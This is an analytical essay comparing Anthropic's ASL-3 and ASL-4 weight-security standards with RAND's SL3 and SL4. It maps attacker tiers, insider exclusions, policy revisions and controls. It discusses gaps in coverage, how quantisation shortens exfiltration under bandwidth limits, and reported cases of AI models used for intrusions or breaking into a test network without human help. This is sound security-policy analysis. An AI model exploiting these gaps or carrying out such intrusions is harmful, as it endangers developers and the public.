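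Another dispute is whether an insider has to work for Anthropic. Customers can use Claude through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and some people at those companies may be able to reach the machines that run it. Critics have objected that if these people count as sophisticated insiders, the standard doesn't cover attacks by hundreds of people outside Anthropic, some at its competitors. The text partly supports a narrower reading, in which only people who work for Anthropic are insiders. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic must separately document how models in a partner's environment will meet the standard. On that reading, a cloud company that set out to steal Claude would be a corporate espionage team and therefore in scope. But Anthropic never defined "insider", so neither reading is certain.

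Excluding these insiders also makes the protection against outsiders harder to assess. Organised criminals are in scope, and an obvious way for them to reach the weights is to take over an engineer's laptop and use the engineer's access. If the engineer could steal the weights without help, the criminals probably could too, unless some defence can distinguish them from the engineer. A company that is highly protected against these criminals should therefore have many of the defences that would stop a dishonest engineer. Anthropic has some of them, such as requiring a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights. Because the standard excludes these insiders, it does not require such defences to work against a dishonest engineer, even if they sometimes do.

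Anthropic's wording does not make clear whether ASL-3 security covers bribery, because a gang that pays an engineer to copy the weights is in scope but the engineer is not.

### What remained after version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) removed the ASL-3 security standard as a formal requirement but kept the name. Anthropic promised to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, and reserved the right to change the details as long as the measures remained at least as robust.

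Anthropic's complaint that its lists of required controls were too rigid fits version 1.0 better than version 2.2, which mostly stated outcomes and named controls that Anthropic expected to include. The rewrite also removed the requirement that Anthropic use threat modelling, audit plans and documentation of partners' systems to show that it met the standard. It also dropped the rule that Anthropic would restrict deployment and further training if it could not show this.

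The list of attackers is no longer in the policy either. The closest replacement is in an appendix to the February Risk Report, which describes what ASL-3 safeguards "aim to be". The appendix repeats the phrase "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" and the three exclusions, but not the full list of attackers in scope. Elsewhere, the report names cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies as examples, and describes the threat model as covering "non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders". That description doesn't mention terrorist organisations, but they are presumably still in scope as non-state actors. It is unclear whether untargeted state programmes are still in scope, since they don't fit the description but aren't among the exclusions.

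According to the report, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had ASL-3 protections at the time, but the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. Anthropic said it kept the terminology because it was "descriptively useful".

Anthropic was still using the ASL label in the summer of 2026. It announced "minor terminology changes" in version 3.3 of its policy that May, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), released six weeks later, still refers to "our ASL-3 protections" and keeps the appendix on ASLs. Between versions 3.0 and 3.4, Anthropic renamed one of its thresholds from "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" to "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", but it did not change the ASL terms.

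For the weapons threshold that used to call for ASL-3 security, Anthropic now recommends that every leading developer make the case that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this argument to require precautions against "opportunistic theft" of the weights, which is close to the wording of the old ASL-2 security standard. Anthropic still plans to maintain ASL-3 protections for its own models, which is more security than it recommends for the industry at this threshold.

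## ASL-3 compared with SL3, attacker by attacker

The case for treating ASL-3 security as equivalent to SL3 rests on three premises:

1. Both standards should stop organised criminals and corporate spies.
2. Both stop short of state operations aimed at the company.
3. Both require strong protection, but not perfect protection.

All three are roughly true, but they don't establish that the standards are equivalent, because none of them covers insiders. RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside the criminals, so the standards are equivalent only if they also treat insiders alike. They clearly haven't since version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which excluded insiders who can get access to systems that process weights. Version 2.2 is the best text to compare with SL3, because it was in force when Anthropic activated ASL-3 and Anthropic has not published a fuller list of attackers since.

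### Testing the three premises

The two lists of criminals and spies are almost the same. RAND's examples of OC3 attackers include world-renowned criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial espionage organisations, and Anthropic's list includes all three. The standards differ only when an attacker has a lot of money or people. RAND's tier ends at $1 million and ten people, while Anthropic sets no limit for private attackers until they have "state-level resourcing or backing". A gang that spends $3 million on a theft is therefore beyond OC3 but probably still in scope for ASL-3.

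Criminals can raise that kind of money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on people who used Claude for crime and espionage, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. A single payment of that size would fund an operation above RAND's ceiling.

RAND's tiers depend on the resources an operation has, whoever runs it, so a state operation that doesn't draw on the state's full resources can fall into a lower tier. Suppose a government gives five contractors $200,000 and three months to steal Claude's weights, but no help from its spies and no access to communications it has intercepted. That looks like an OC3 operation, so SL3 should stop it. ASL-3 does not cover it, because Anthropic excludes state-sponsored programmes that "specifically target us".

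A state-run team of five people with $200,000 is much closer to OC3 than to OC4, which describes an operation with 100 people and $10 million. RAND advises choosing the closest tier in awkward cases, so the team counts as OC3 even though its government can at least decline to prosecute it. RAND does include legal cover among the resources of an OC4 operation, and if that alone were enough to move a small team up a tier, this difference between the standards would nearly disappear.

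The third premise, about the degree of protection, is harder to test because neither organisation gave a number for it. RAND's wording is that a system at SL3 "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers. Anthropic used nearly the same phrase for ASL-2, which should "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", but for ASL-3 it wrote "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

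RAND and Anthropic use the word "most" differently. RAND uses it for SL4, but not for SL3, to allow for a minority of operations that succeed. Anthropic probably uses it to limit the kinds of attacker, since lists of the groups in and out of scope come right after it. If so, Anthropic should be highly protected against every group listed as in scope. "Most" could also mean that a few of those groups might get through, but then there would be little point in listing them.

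"Highly protected" also sounds stronger than "likely". A defence that stops 60 percent of attacks will "likely" stop the next one, but few people would call the weights behind it highly protected. Anthropic refers to "attempts" in the plural, which may mean that the protection has to hold against all of them together. Suppose ten gangs each try once a year and their chances are independent. To keep the yearly risk of losing the weights below 10 percent, the defence would need about a 99 percent chance of stopping each gang.

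Against the attackers it covers, then, ASL-3 requires at least as much protection as SL3 and perhaps a good deal more.

### The comparison in full

The table takes both definitions literally. SL3 also covers anything at OC1 or OC2.

| Attacker | RAND's tier | Does SL3 cover it? | Does ASL-3 cover it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists | OC1 to OC3, depending on resources | Yes | Yes | Match |
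| Criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies within OC3's limits | OC3 | Yes | Yes | Match |
| The same groups with more money or people, but without a state's resources or backing | Between OC3 and OC4 | Not reliably | Yes | Mismatch: ASL-3 is broader |
| Employee with no access to systems that process weights and no way to request it, acting alone or for a gang | OC3 | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Employee who has such access or can request it | OC3 | Yes | No | Mismatch: ASL-3 is weaker |
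| Employee working for a state | OC3 if the state gives little help, otherwise OC4 or OC5 | Only at OC3 | No | Partial mismatch: ASL-3 is weaker |
| State campaign that uses broad, untargeted techniques | Usually OC1 or OC2 | Yes | Yes | Match |
| State operation aimed at the company, within OC3's limits | OC3 | Yes | No | Mismatch: ASL-3 is weaker |
| Standard state operation aimed at the company | OC4 | No | No | Match |
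| Top-priority state operation aimed at the company | OC5 | No | No | Match |
| The roughly ten private groups that Anthropic excludes | Probably OC4 | No | No | Probable match |

ASL-3 is weaker than SL3 against insiders with access, some employees who work for a state, and low-budget state operations aimed at Anthropic. Both standards cover ordinary criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and low-access employees, but exclude the more serious state operations. ASL-3 is broader than SL3 only for private groups whose capabilities exceed OC3 without a state's help.

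The gap on insiders is the most serious of these. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about many advanced attacks but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and that companies should put significant effort into reducing it. Reaching SL3 would protect a company against nearly every attacker on Anthropic's list, apart from unusually rich or large private groups. But a company could meet ASL-3 without any reliable defence against its own engineers, which would leave it well short of SL3.

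### Five borderline attackers

An engineer at Anthropic may have no standing access to the weights but be able to request an hour of it. SL3 covers this engineer because its definition includes "insider threats" without excluding those who have access. RAND also recommends that the outside experts who stage mock attacks at SL3 test insider threats. ASL-3 does not cover the engineer because it excludes insiders who "can request time-limited access".

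If Anthropic took away the engineer's right to request access, the engineer would become a "basic" insider and fall within ASL-3's scope. Anthropic can therefore bring more of its staff into scope by shortening the list of people who may request access. RAND recommends much the same step for SL3, so Anthropic could narrow the gap between the standards on this point without rewriting its policy.

Both standards cover a criminal group that has bought a zero-day, as long as the price fits within RAND's budget for OC3. RAND's definition of OC3 does not rule out zero-days, and its advice for SL3 is to assume that attackers have them. The group falls under ASL-3 because it lacks "state-level resourcing or backing". A group that pays $100,000 can stay within OC3. One that pays $2.5 million, the top of the price range that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cited, exceeds the OC3 budget, but ASL-3 still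 covers it.

SL3 and ASL-3 both cover a team of ten people who spend $1 million and build a novel attack chain. The team is at the very top of OC3, and SL3 covers it because RAND's definition limits a team's size, budget, time, skill and infrastructure but not its originality. Anthropic's policy mentions "novel attack chains" among its exclusions, but it excludes a private group only if the group can build such chains and also has a state's resources or backing. By RAND's figures, a standard state operation can have ten times this team's budget, so the exclusion doesn't apply.

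Anthropic's reason for the exclusion supports this reading, since nobody could safely assume that the model would add little to the harm ten people with $1 million can do. But suppose a government hires the same ten people, gives them only the same $1 million, and asks them to steal Claude's weights. SL3 still covers the attack, but ASL-3 no longer does, because the team is now part of a "state-sponsored" programme that targets Anthropic, even if it uses the same exploits against the same servers.

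Both standards cover attacks in which a state service sends the same phishing email to thousands of companies. ASL-3 covers them because it includes "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". RAND defines SL2 as covering "moderate-effort or nontargeted attacks" and gives untargeted campaigns by capable hacker groups as an example, so SL3, the higher level, covers them too.

However, a campaign can start out broad and become targeted. In one case from Anthropic's September report, hackers whose methods were consistent with Russian state espionage compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. They collected data on guests in general, then used it to target people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. If an Anthropic engineer had been staying at one of those hotels, ASL-3 would have covered the initial data collection but not a later attempt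 to use the engineer's laptop to reach the weights. SL3 would have covered both, provided the whole operation stayed within OC3's limits, which seems unlikely for a campaign of that size.

An untargeted attack can also be novel. For example, a state could use a new chain of exploits to hide malicious code in a popular software package. Anthropic explains "broad-based and non-targeted" as meaning "not novel attack chains", so the policy doesn't make clear whether ASL-3 covers an attack that is both broad and novel.

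The last case is a junior employee whom a foreign state has recruited. ASL-3 does not cover this employee, because version 2.2 excludes "state-compromised insiders" however junior they are. It would cover the same employee stealing for personal gain or for a gang, if the employee has no access to the relevant systems and cannot request it. SL3 covers the state's recruit only if the state contributes little more than money and instructions.

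The exclusion of insiders recruited by states probably matters less in practice than on paper. A monitoring system can flag an unusual download regardless of who is paying the employee, so Anthropic's controls against basic insiders should also stop many of those recruited by states. But Anthropic has declined to promise that those controls would be enough against someone with a state's help.

### Sorting by capacity and sorting by identity

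The two standards treat these cases differently because RAND sorts operations by their capacity, while Anthropic sorts mainly by who the attacker is and, for states, by whether the attacker has singled out Anthropic. Both organisations ultimately need to know what the attacker can do, and each uses a proxy that is fairly easy to describe.

Anthropic's approach suits its concern about who would gain a dangerous ability from the weights, which has little to do with how skilled the thief's hackers are. People building defences can make better use of RAND's approach, because a lock or firewall has to withstand a technique regardless of who uses it.

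Both scales consider an attacker's motives as well as its capacity. Anthropic's exclusion for private groups depends partly on their capacity. RAND's feasibility scores take into account whether attackers would be willing to go ahead given the costs and risks, and a state's priorities largely determine whether its operation is OC4 or OC5. Being a target raises the tier on RAND's scale only if the attacker commits more resources, whereas on Anthropic's it is enough to put a state out of scope.

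The difference would matter after a theft. To decide whether ASL-3 security should have prevented it, investigators would need to know who took the weights and, if it was a state, whether it had been targeting Anthropic. To decide the same about SL3, they would need to estimate the operation's size and cost. Both are hard, but attribution has recently become harder. Anthropic wrote in September that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation" for its own investigators.

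A group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 illustrates the problem. Its members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, and two were undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. They targeted about fifty organisations, including several government agencies, and collected material that matched the priorities of a state intelligence service. Anthropic described this as espionage but did not name a state sponsor. If the group had stolen model weights, we would need to know whom it worked for to say whether ASL-3 was supposed to stop it.

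### What AI does to both definitions

GTG-10007 also shows why an attacker's resources have become a poorer guide to its ability. The group set up workflows in which Claude searched for flaws in network equipment around the clock, and one of them produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In 2024, RAND rated access to zero-days at scale as much more feasible for OC4 attackers than for OC3 attackers. The evidence from GTG-10007 is limited because many of the findings were only "possible" and all of the group's hands-on break-ins were against Chinese victims. Still, a group that included students was attempting work that RAND associated mainly with states.

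Stolen computing power makes RAND's budgets less informative too. Anthropic described a French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, which let software use an AI model at the key owner's expense. The hacktivist also broke into at least four sites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, popular software for running websites. The operation would be modest by money and headcount, but the keys' owners were paying for much of the labour.

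These attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. A test by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, gives some idea of what newer models can do without their safeguards. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a simulated company network, its hardest cyber test so far. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, although the designers had not planted a way in, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

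*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

Such a run would be an OC1 operation, the tier for amateurs, if it were classified by budget and time alone, yet nobody would expect a system at SL1 to withstand it. RAND also uses skill and infrastructure to define its tiers, and a capable model without safeguards could reasonably count as either. Someone has to decide whether it does, because the dollar figures alone no longer put the attack in a sensible tier.

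The test doesn't show that a company at SL3 would lose its weights. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes continuous monitoring by people and software, so the test left out an important part of what should stop an OC3 attacker. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. But a thief with a copy of the weights could remove many of those safeguards and use the stolen model to help with the next theft.

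The result also matters for Anthropic's exclusions. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI assigned this level to GPT-6.2 Astra, and the institute concluded that its results supported the rating for both Astra models. Anthropic had used a similar ability, building novel attack chains with zero-days, to help identify the roughly ten private groups that ASL-3 excludes. If many groups can get that ability from a model, only the other half of Anthropic's test, a state's resources or backing, still sets the excluded groups apart.

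The two standards could therefore come to differ even on ordinary criminals, where they now agree. If a very capable model moved a gang from OC3 up to OC4, ASL-3 would still cover the gang but SL3 would not.

Anthropic currently promises to keep its security measures at least as robust as before. That does not fully account for attackers becoming more capable, because the standard is the company's own past security rather than what attackers can do now. Anthropic could keep the promise even as criminals became able to defeat its defences, and the weights would then no longer be "highly protected" against them.

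So far, AI seems mostly to have made attacks more numerous rather than more original. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked increase in such attacks since September. The agency said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and it mainly blamed widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. On this evidence, few criminals yet have the abilities shown in the Zero Energy test, and a company with sound basic security can still stop most of them.

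More attacks are a problem even if none is original, since each is another chance to succeed. The Russian-speaking criminal who had sought up to $2.5 million from one victim later attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days by adapting a single successful method to each, which shows how easily one attacker can now make many attempts. The criminal wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and tried more than a dozen approaches, all of which failed. This is only weak evidence for ASL-3 security, because the criminal went after AI vendors and their API keys, and Anthropic did not report any attempt on the weights.

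## What Anthropic took from RAND, and how its security measures compare

ASL-3 security and SL3 cover different attackers, but some of Anthropic's security measures come from RAND's research. Anthropic published version 1.0 of its policy in September 2023, eight months before RAND's final report. It had developed the security measures in consultation with the people writing that report, and it named two of them, Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs.

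RAND, in turn, thanked Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, for contributing to the ideas in its report. Some of the same people influenced both organisations' measures, which partly explains any similarity between them. That similarity is therefore not independent confirmation that the measures are the right ones.

### The list Anthropic promised

Version 1.0 covers ASL-3 security measures in eight short paragraphs, which Anthropic based on RAND's then-forthcoming report. The measures include keeping the weights in centralised, restricted storage, letting staff use them through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, and setting traps for intruders. A footnote excludes from scope about ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing, so that exclusion dates from 2023, not from version 2.0.

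Anthropic described these paragraphs as a preview. It promised that after RAND's report came out, it would publish a more comprehensive list of the measures it had implemented for ASL-2 and ASL-3, but it set no deadline.

RAND published the report in May 2024, and Anthropic published neither list in the next five months. On 15 October it replaced the policy with version 2.0, which no longer contained the promise. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had never published the ASL-3 list. In the changelog, Anthropic said it had made its ASL-3 requirements less prescriptive so that it could adapt its safeguards more flexibly, but it did not mention the promise.

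On the same day, however, Anthropic posted a page describing 17 security controls it planned for ASL-3. One critic who had overlooked the page praised it after finding it. It is much more detailed than the 2023 preview. For example, version 1.0 called only for "effective honeypots", while the 2024 plans include fake model weights that reveal an intruder looking for the real ones. But Anthropic called the plans non-binding, and although it said many of the measures were already in place, it didn't specify which.

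Anthropic came closest to providing the promised list in May 2025, a year after RAND's report, when it activated ASL-3 and described measures it had introduced. It explained four of the more than 100 new controls in some detail and named others briefly.

Anthropic therefore didn't keep the promise as worded, though it later published part of what it had promised. The delay on ASL-3 is excusable, since Anthropic could hardly list everything it had implemented for a standard it was still preparing to meet. The same reason doesn't apply to ASL-2, which was already in force in 2023. For that level, version 2.0 repeats the six paragraphs of version 1.0 almost word for word.

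It also removed from them the monitoring for distillation, where someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers. Anthropic reasoned that models under ASL-2 were not yet dangerous enough to need this monitoring. RAND counts distillation among its 38 attack vectors, so on this point Anthropic moved further from RAND after the report came out.

One good reason not to publish a complete list of security measures is that it would show attackers what a company lacks. Anthropic said it had left out sensitive details for this reason. One critic also came to think that committing to particular measures in advance would waste effort, because nobody yet knows which will work best. That is a good argument against promising measures years ahead, but not against reporting existing ones, which Anthropic had promised to do.

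### How Anthropic referred to RAND up to 2025

| Document | Reference to RAND's report | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic consulted its authors and based the ASL-2 and ASL-3 measures on it | A source of ideas |
| Version 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic lists it among existing guidance to align with "where appropriate" | One source of guidance among several |
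| Planned ASL-3 controls, October 2024 | None | No claim |
| Version 2.1, March 2025 | Same clause as version 2.0 | One source of guidance among several |
| Version 2.2, May 2025 | Same clause as version 2.0 | One source of guidance among several |
| ASL-3 activation report, May 2025 | Only in an appendix that quotes version 2.2 | No new claim |

Anthropic does not claim in any of these passages to meet SL3, nor does it describe ASL-3 as roughly equivalent to SL3. The clause that Anthropic introduced in version 2.0 and kept in versions 2.1 and 2.2 commits the company to very little. "Where appropriate" lets Anthropic decide which of RAND's recommendations to follow. The clause also doesn't specify which of the five levels in RAND's report it refers to, so a company at SL2 could say just as truthfully that it aligns with the report where appropriate.

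When Anthropic explained in May 2025 how it had followed existing guidance, it cited certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, for which outside auditors examine a company's security practices, and a catalogue of controls from NIST, the American standards agency. It did not cite RAND's report, but this doesn't mean much, because there is no SL3 certificate to obtain. Anthropic could still have published its own comparison with the SL3 benchmark.

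Anthropic may have taken the phrase "can likely thwart" in its ASL-2 standard from RAND's definitions of its security levels, which also use it. The phrase was not in version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic added it in version 2.0, five months after RAND's report. If Anthropic did borrow the phrase, its choice not to use it for ASL-3 suggests that it did not see ASL-3 as the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic did not refer to RAND's numbered levels until version 3.0.

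### Tracing the controls back to version 1.0

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists ten notable controls that protect the weights. Most had already appeared in the activation report. The table compares the ten controls with the measures in version 1.0 that Anthropic based on RAND's work.

| Control in February 2026 | What it does | Counterpart in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down anyone copying weights out of a protected environment | None |
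| Two-person approval | Requires a second employee to approve access to the weights | ASL-3: controls that involve several people |
| Approved-software list | Lets employees' devices run only approved programs | ASL-3: only allowed software on devices |
| Hardware keys | Stop a fake login page from capturing a usable login | ASL-2: security keys for highly sensitive interactions |
| Device authorisation | Lets only approved company devices sign in to systems that hold weights | ASL-2: access from approved devices |
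| Cloud storage restrictions | Prevent anyone from saving weights outside Anthropic's security perimeter | ASL-2 and ASL-3: restricted storage |
| Short sessions | Make privileged cloud users sign in again every hour | None |
| Network segmentation | Separates systems by sensitivity, so a break-in is harder to extend | ASL-2 and ASL-3: segmentation |
| Central monitoring | Collects activity logs and flags unusual patterns | ASL-2 and ASL-3: monitoring |
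| Network source rules | Reject stolen credentials used from an unapproved network | None |

Seven of the ten controls have a counterpart in version 1.0. Anthropic may not have taken them from RAND, because many companies that take security seriously use the same ones. In 2025, Anthropic itself described many of its new measures as established best practice and singled out only the limits on outgoing data as unusual and experimental.

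Hardware keys and device authorisation were ASL-2 measures in 2023, so they aren't evidence that Anthropic has gone beyond its own baseline. They still belong on the list because ASL-3 builds on ASL-2, just as each of RAND's benchmarks builds on the one before it.

### Anthropic's controls against six SL3 measures

Six of the measures that RAND recommends for SL3 allow a more direct comparison. They include the protections against insiders, where the two standards differ most. "Not disclosed" means Anthropic did not describe the measure as in place in either the activation report or the Risk Report's appendix on weight security.

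| RAND's measure for SL3 | What Anthropic has published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights | Staff get temporary access with a colleague's approval, but Anthropic gives no figure for how many may request it | Partial |
| Interfaces that let people use the weights but make copying hard | In 2024, Anthropic planned research tools without direct access to the weights | Not disclosed |
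| Measures against insider threats | Two-person approval and permissions based on an employee's role, but ASL-3 excludes insiders with access | Partial |
| Continuous monitoring by people and software | Central logs, automated alerts and intrusion detection, with manual checks of access to the weights in the 2024 plans | Present |
| Mock attacks by outside experts, including insider threats | Outside experts simulate attacks, but insider scenarios appear only in the 2024 plans | Partial |
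| Defences that assume attackers may have zero-days | Several layers of controls, but no account of how well they withstand a zero-day | Partial |

Anthropic has published only a selection of its controls, so none of the six measures is marked "absent." If a measure isn't mentioned, Anthropic may lack it or may use it without disclosing it. For public safety reasons, Anthropic also redacted part of its description of two-person approval.

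The copy-resistant interfaces are the most important item Anthropic has not disclosed. With such an interface, a researcher sends an experiment to a protected system, which runs the model and returns only the results. Two-person approval controls who gets access but not what they can do with it. An engineer with a plausible reason might get an hour's access and use it to start copying the model, which a well-designed interface would prevent.

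A control may also be present but too weak for the attackers SL3 should stop. In 2025, Anthropic said that its approved-software list and device-monitoring software together block "less sophisticated malware". This helps against ordinary criminals, but RAND's OC3 syndicates employ experienced professionals, who might exploit a flaw in an approved program instead of installing their own. Anthropic would then depend on its other defenses, such as segmentation and limits on outgoing data.

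### How limiting outgoing data slows theft

An egress bandwidth control limits how much data can leave a protected computing environment each second. It works because model weights are enormous, while most of what needs to leave, such as a model's written answers, is small. An attacker who has defeated the other defences would still have to get the weights out under this limit.

Transferring a file takes at least as long as its size divided by the transfer rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The rates below are also invented, because Anthropic has not published its limits.

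| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

The delay helps only if someone notices the theft in time, so the transfer limit and the speed of detection have to be planned together. If the security team needs three days to spot the transfer and cut it off, a limit of 100 megabits per second is too high, because the thief will have finished more than a day earlier. At 10 megabits per second, the thief would have about 16 percent of the file by then, which isn't enough to run the model.

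A thief can shrink the file by storing each weight with fewer bits, as developers often do to make a model cheaper to run, usually with some loss of quality. Going from 16 bits to 4 would shrink the 2-terabyte file to half a terabyte and cut the 18.5 days to under five. A company that based its limit on the full file would then have much less time than it expected.

Ordinary traffic also makes it hard to set a very low limit. A service that sends its customers a total of a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would need 32 megabits per second, so a lower limit on the whole service would cut customers off. But a thief who could disguise the weights as answers and use all of that capacity could copy the 2 terabytes in less than six days. One solution is to set a much lower limit for each machine, and to check where the data is going as well as how much is sent.

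Anthropic called its limits preliminary in May 2025. It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they weren't low enough yet. Setting them had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because it first had to work out how data was leaving its systems. It also saw the limits as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary. In February 2026, Anthropic made the more modest claim that the limits make large-scale theft slower and easier to detect.

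The limits on outgoing data could also help against the insiders whom ASL-3 excludes from its scope, since an engineer with approved access still has to get the weights out. They don't stop someone from carrying out a storage device, and they don't prevent distillation, which doesn't require the weights. They also protect only the environments where they apply. In 2025, Anthropic listed nine kinds of control that partners running its models must have, including access approval and audit logs. The list, which was not exhaustive, did not include limits on outgoing data.

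### What similar measures can show

Even if Anthropic and RAND list the same measure, Anthropic's version might not stop an OC3 attacker, because controls with the same name can differ greatly in strength.

Two-person approval, for example, could mean that a colleague carefully questions every request, or that a busy colleague clicks "approve" fifty times a day. Anthropic has found something like the second problem elsewhere in the company. Its employees review many commands before Claude Code, its programming tool, runs them, but the reviews appear weak against even simple attempts to disguise a harmful command. Anthropic thinks this is because almost none of the commands are malicious, so reviewers stop expecting trouble. Staff may well take more care over access to the weights, but almost all of those requests are presumably legitimate too.

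In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, but it did not say how many exceptions and bypasses there were or whether any affected the model weights.

Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks, and it reported 5.2 percent when it activated the standard. A year earlier, it had given a figure of around 8 percent. The share can fall while the security team grows if the rest of the company grows faster, and neither figure measures the team's ability to stop a theft.

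Differences between the lists are also hard to interpret, because an unusual control could make up for a missing one. For example, very strict limits on outgoing data might compensate for research tools that give staff direct access to the weights, depending on the actual limit and how quickly the security team reacts.

Test results would be better evidence of security than a longer list of controls. Anthropic said that outside auditors reviewed its initial design for ASL-3 and made important suggestions, and that outside experts regularly stage attacks on its systems. It did not publish the suggestions or say how close any of the simulated attackers got to the weights.

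## ASL-4 security compared with SL4

Anthropic used the name "ASL-4" from September 2023 until February 2026 without ever publishing a security standard for it. ASL-3 security has a list of attackers that can be compared with RAND's definition of SL3, but ASL-4 security has only a short description in a table. Comparing it with SL4 therefore requires inferring which attackers Anthropic probably had in mind. The answer affects how much Anthropic gave up in version 3.0 of its policy, when it stopped using ASLs for future models and began to refer to SL4 by name.

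### What Anthropic wrote about ASL-4

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic offered only early thoughts on ASL-4. It imagined models that had become the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, that could survive and copy themselves in the real world, or whose weights would greatly help a malicious AI programme. Anthropic later said it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above "largely undefined" because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

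Version 2.0, from October 2024, had a single threshold for AI research. A model could cross it by doing the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically accelerating "effective scaling", which is roughly the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security for such a model and expected to need a higher standard that "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries", especially if the model dramatically accelerated scaling. Anthropic did not call this higher standard ASL-4, and it was still working out which capabilities would require ASL-4 safeguards.

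In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic named the higher standard ASL-4 and split the research threshold in two. It also added a second threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

| Threshold in version 2.1 | What the model could do | Security standard |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 |
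| CBRN-4 | Substantially help moderately resourced state programmes that have expert teams, for example by designing new weapons | ASL-4 (expected) |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate effective scaling | ASL-4 at minimum, perhaps something higher |

The numbering of the thresholds is misleading. The weapons thresholds have the same numbers as the security standards they require, but the research thresholds are numbered one higher than theirs, so AI R&D-4 called for ASL-3 security. Even people publicly defending Anthropic's policy have described AI R&D-4 as an ASL-4 threshold. It also required an "affirmative case", a written argument about the risk that models pursue goals of their own, which has little to do with theft.

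The split also reduced the security Anthropic expected to need for a model able to replace entry-level researchers. Under version 2.0, it expected that such a model would probably need protection from states, but under version 2.1, ASL-3 was enough. Anthropic called these "minor updates" that clarified when it would need more than ASL-3, but the difference could have become important fairly soon. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but admitted that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence.

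Anthropic never published the full ASL-4 standard. In version 2.1, it planned to say more about ASL-4 in a future update and promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Version 2.2 changed the scope of ASL-3 security, and its changelog doesn't mention ASL-4. The next version, 3.0, dropped the standard. GovAI likewise concluded that Anthropic had never clearly defined it.

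That probably did not break the promise in version 2.1, because Anthropic had not found that any model met the conditions for ASL-4. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate research and development in key fields. It also judged that the model could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel chemical or biological weapons, although it called its estimate of that risk substantially uncertain.

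### Which states Anthropic had in mind

"State-level adversaries" could refer to states' standard operations (OC4) or to their top-priority ones (OC5), so ASL-4 could have meant SL4 or SL5.

Read literally, the phrase "state-level adversaries" favours SL5, because it includes the world's best intelligence services and Anthropic did not limit it to their routine work. The AI R&D-5 threshold also makes SL5 look more appropriate. A powerful government might well give top priority to stealing a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research, and SL4 is not designed to stop a top-priority attack by such a government.

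But Anthropic also wrote that AI R&D-5 might need a standard higher than ASL-4. That standard could be SL5 if ASL-4 meant SL4. It's hard to see what it would add if ASL-4 already meant protection from the top-priority operations of the most capable states, since RAND's scale ends at that level, SL5.

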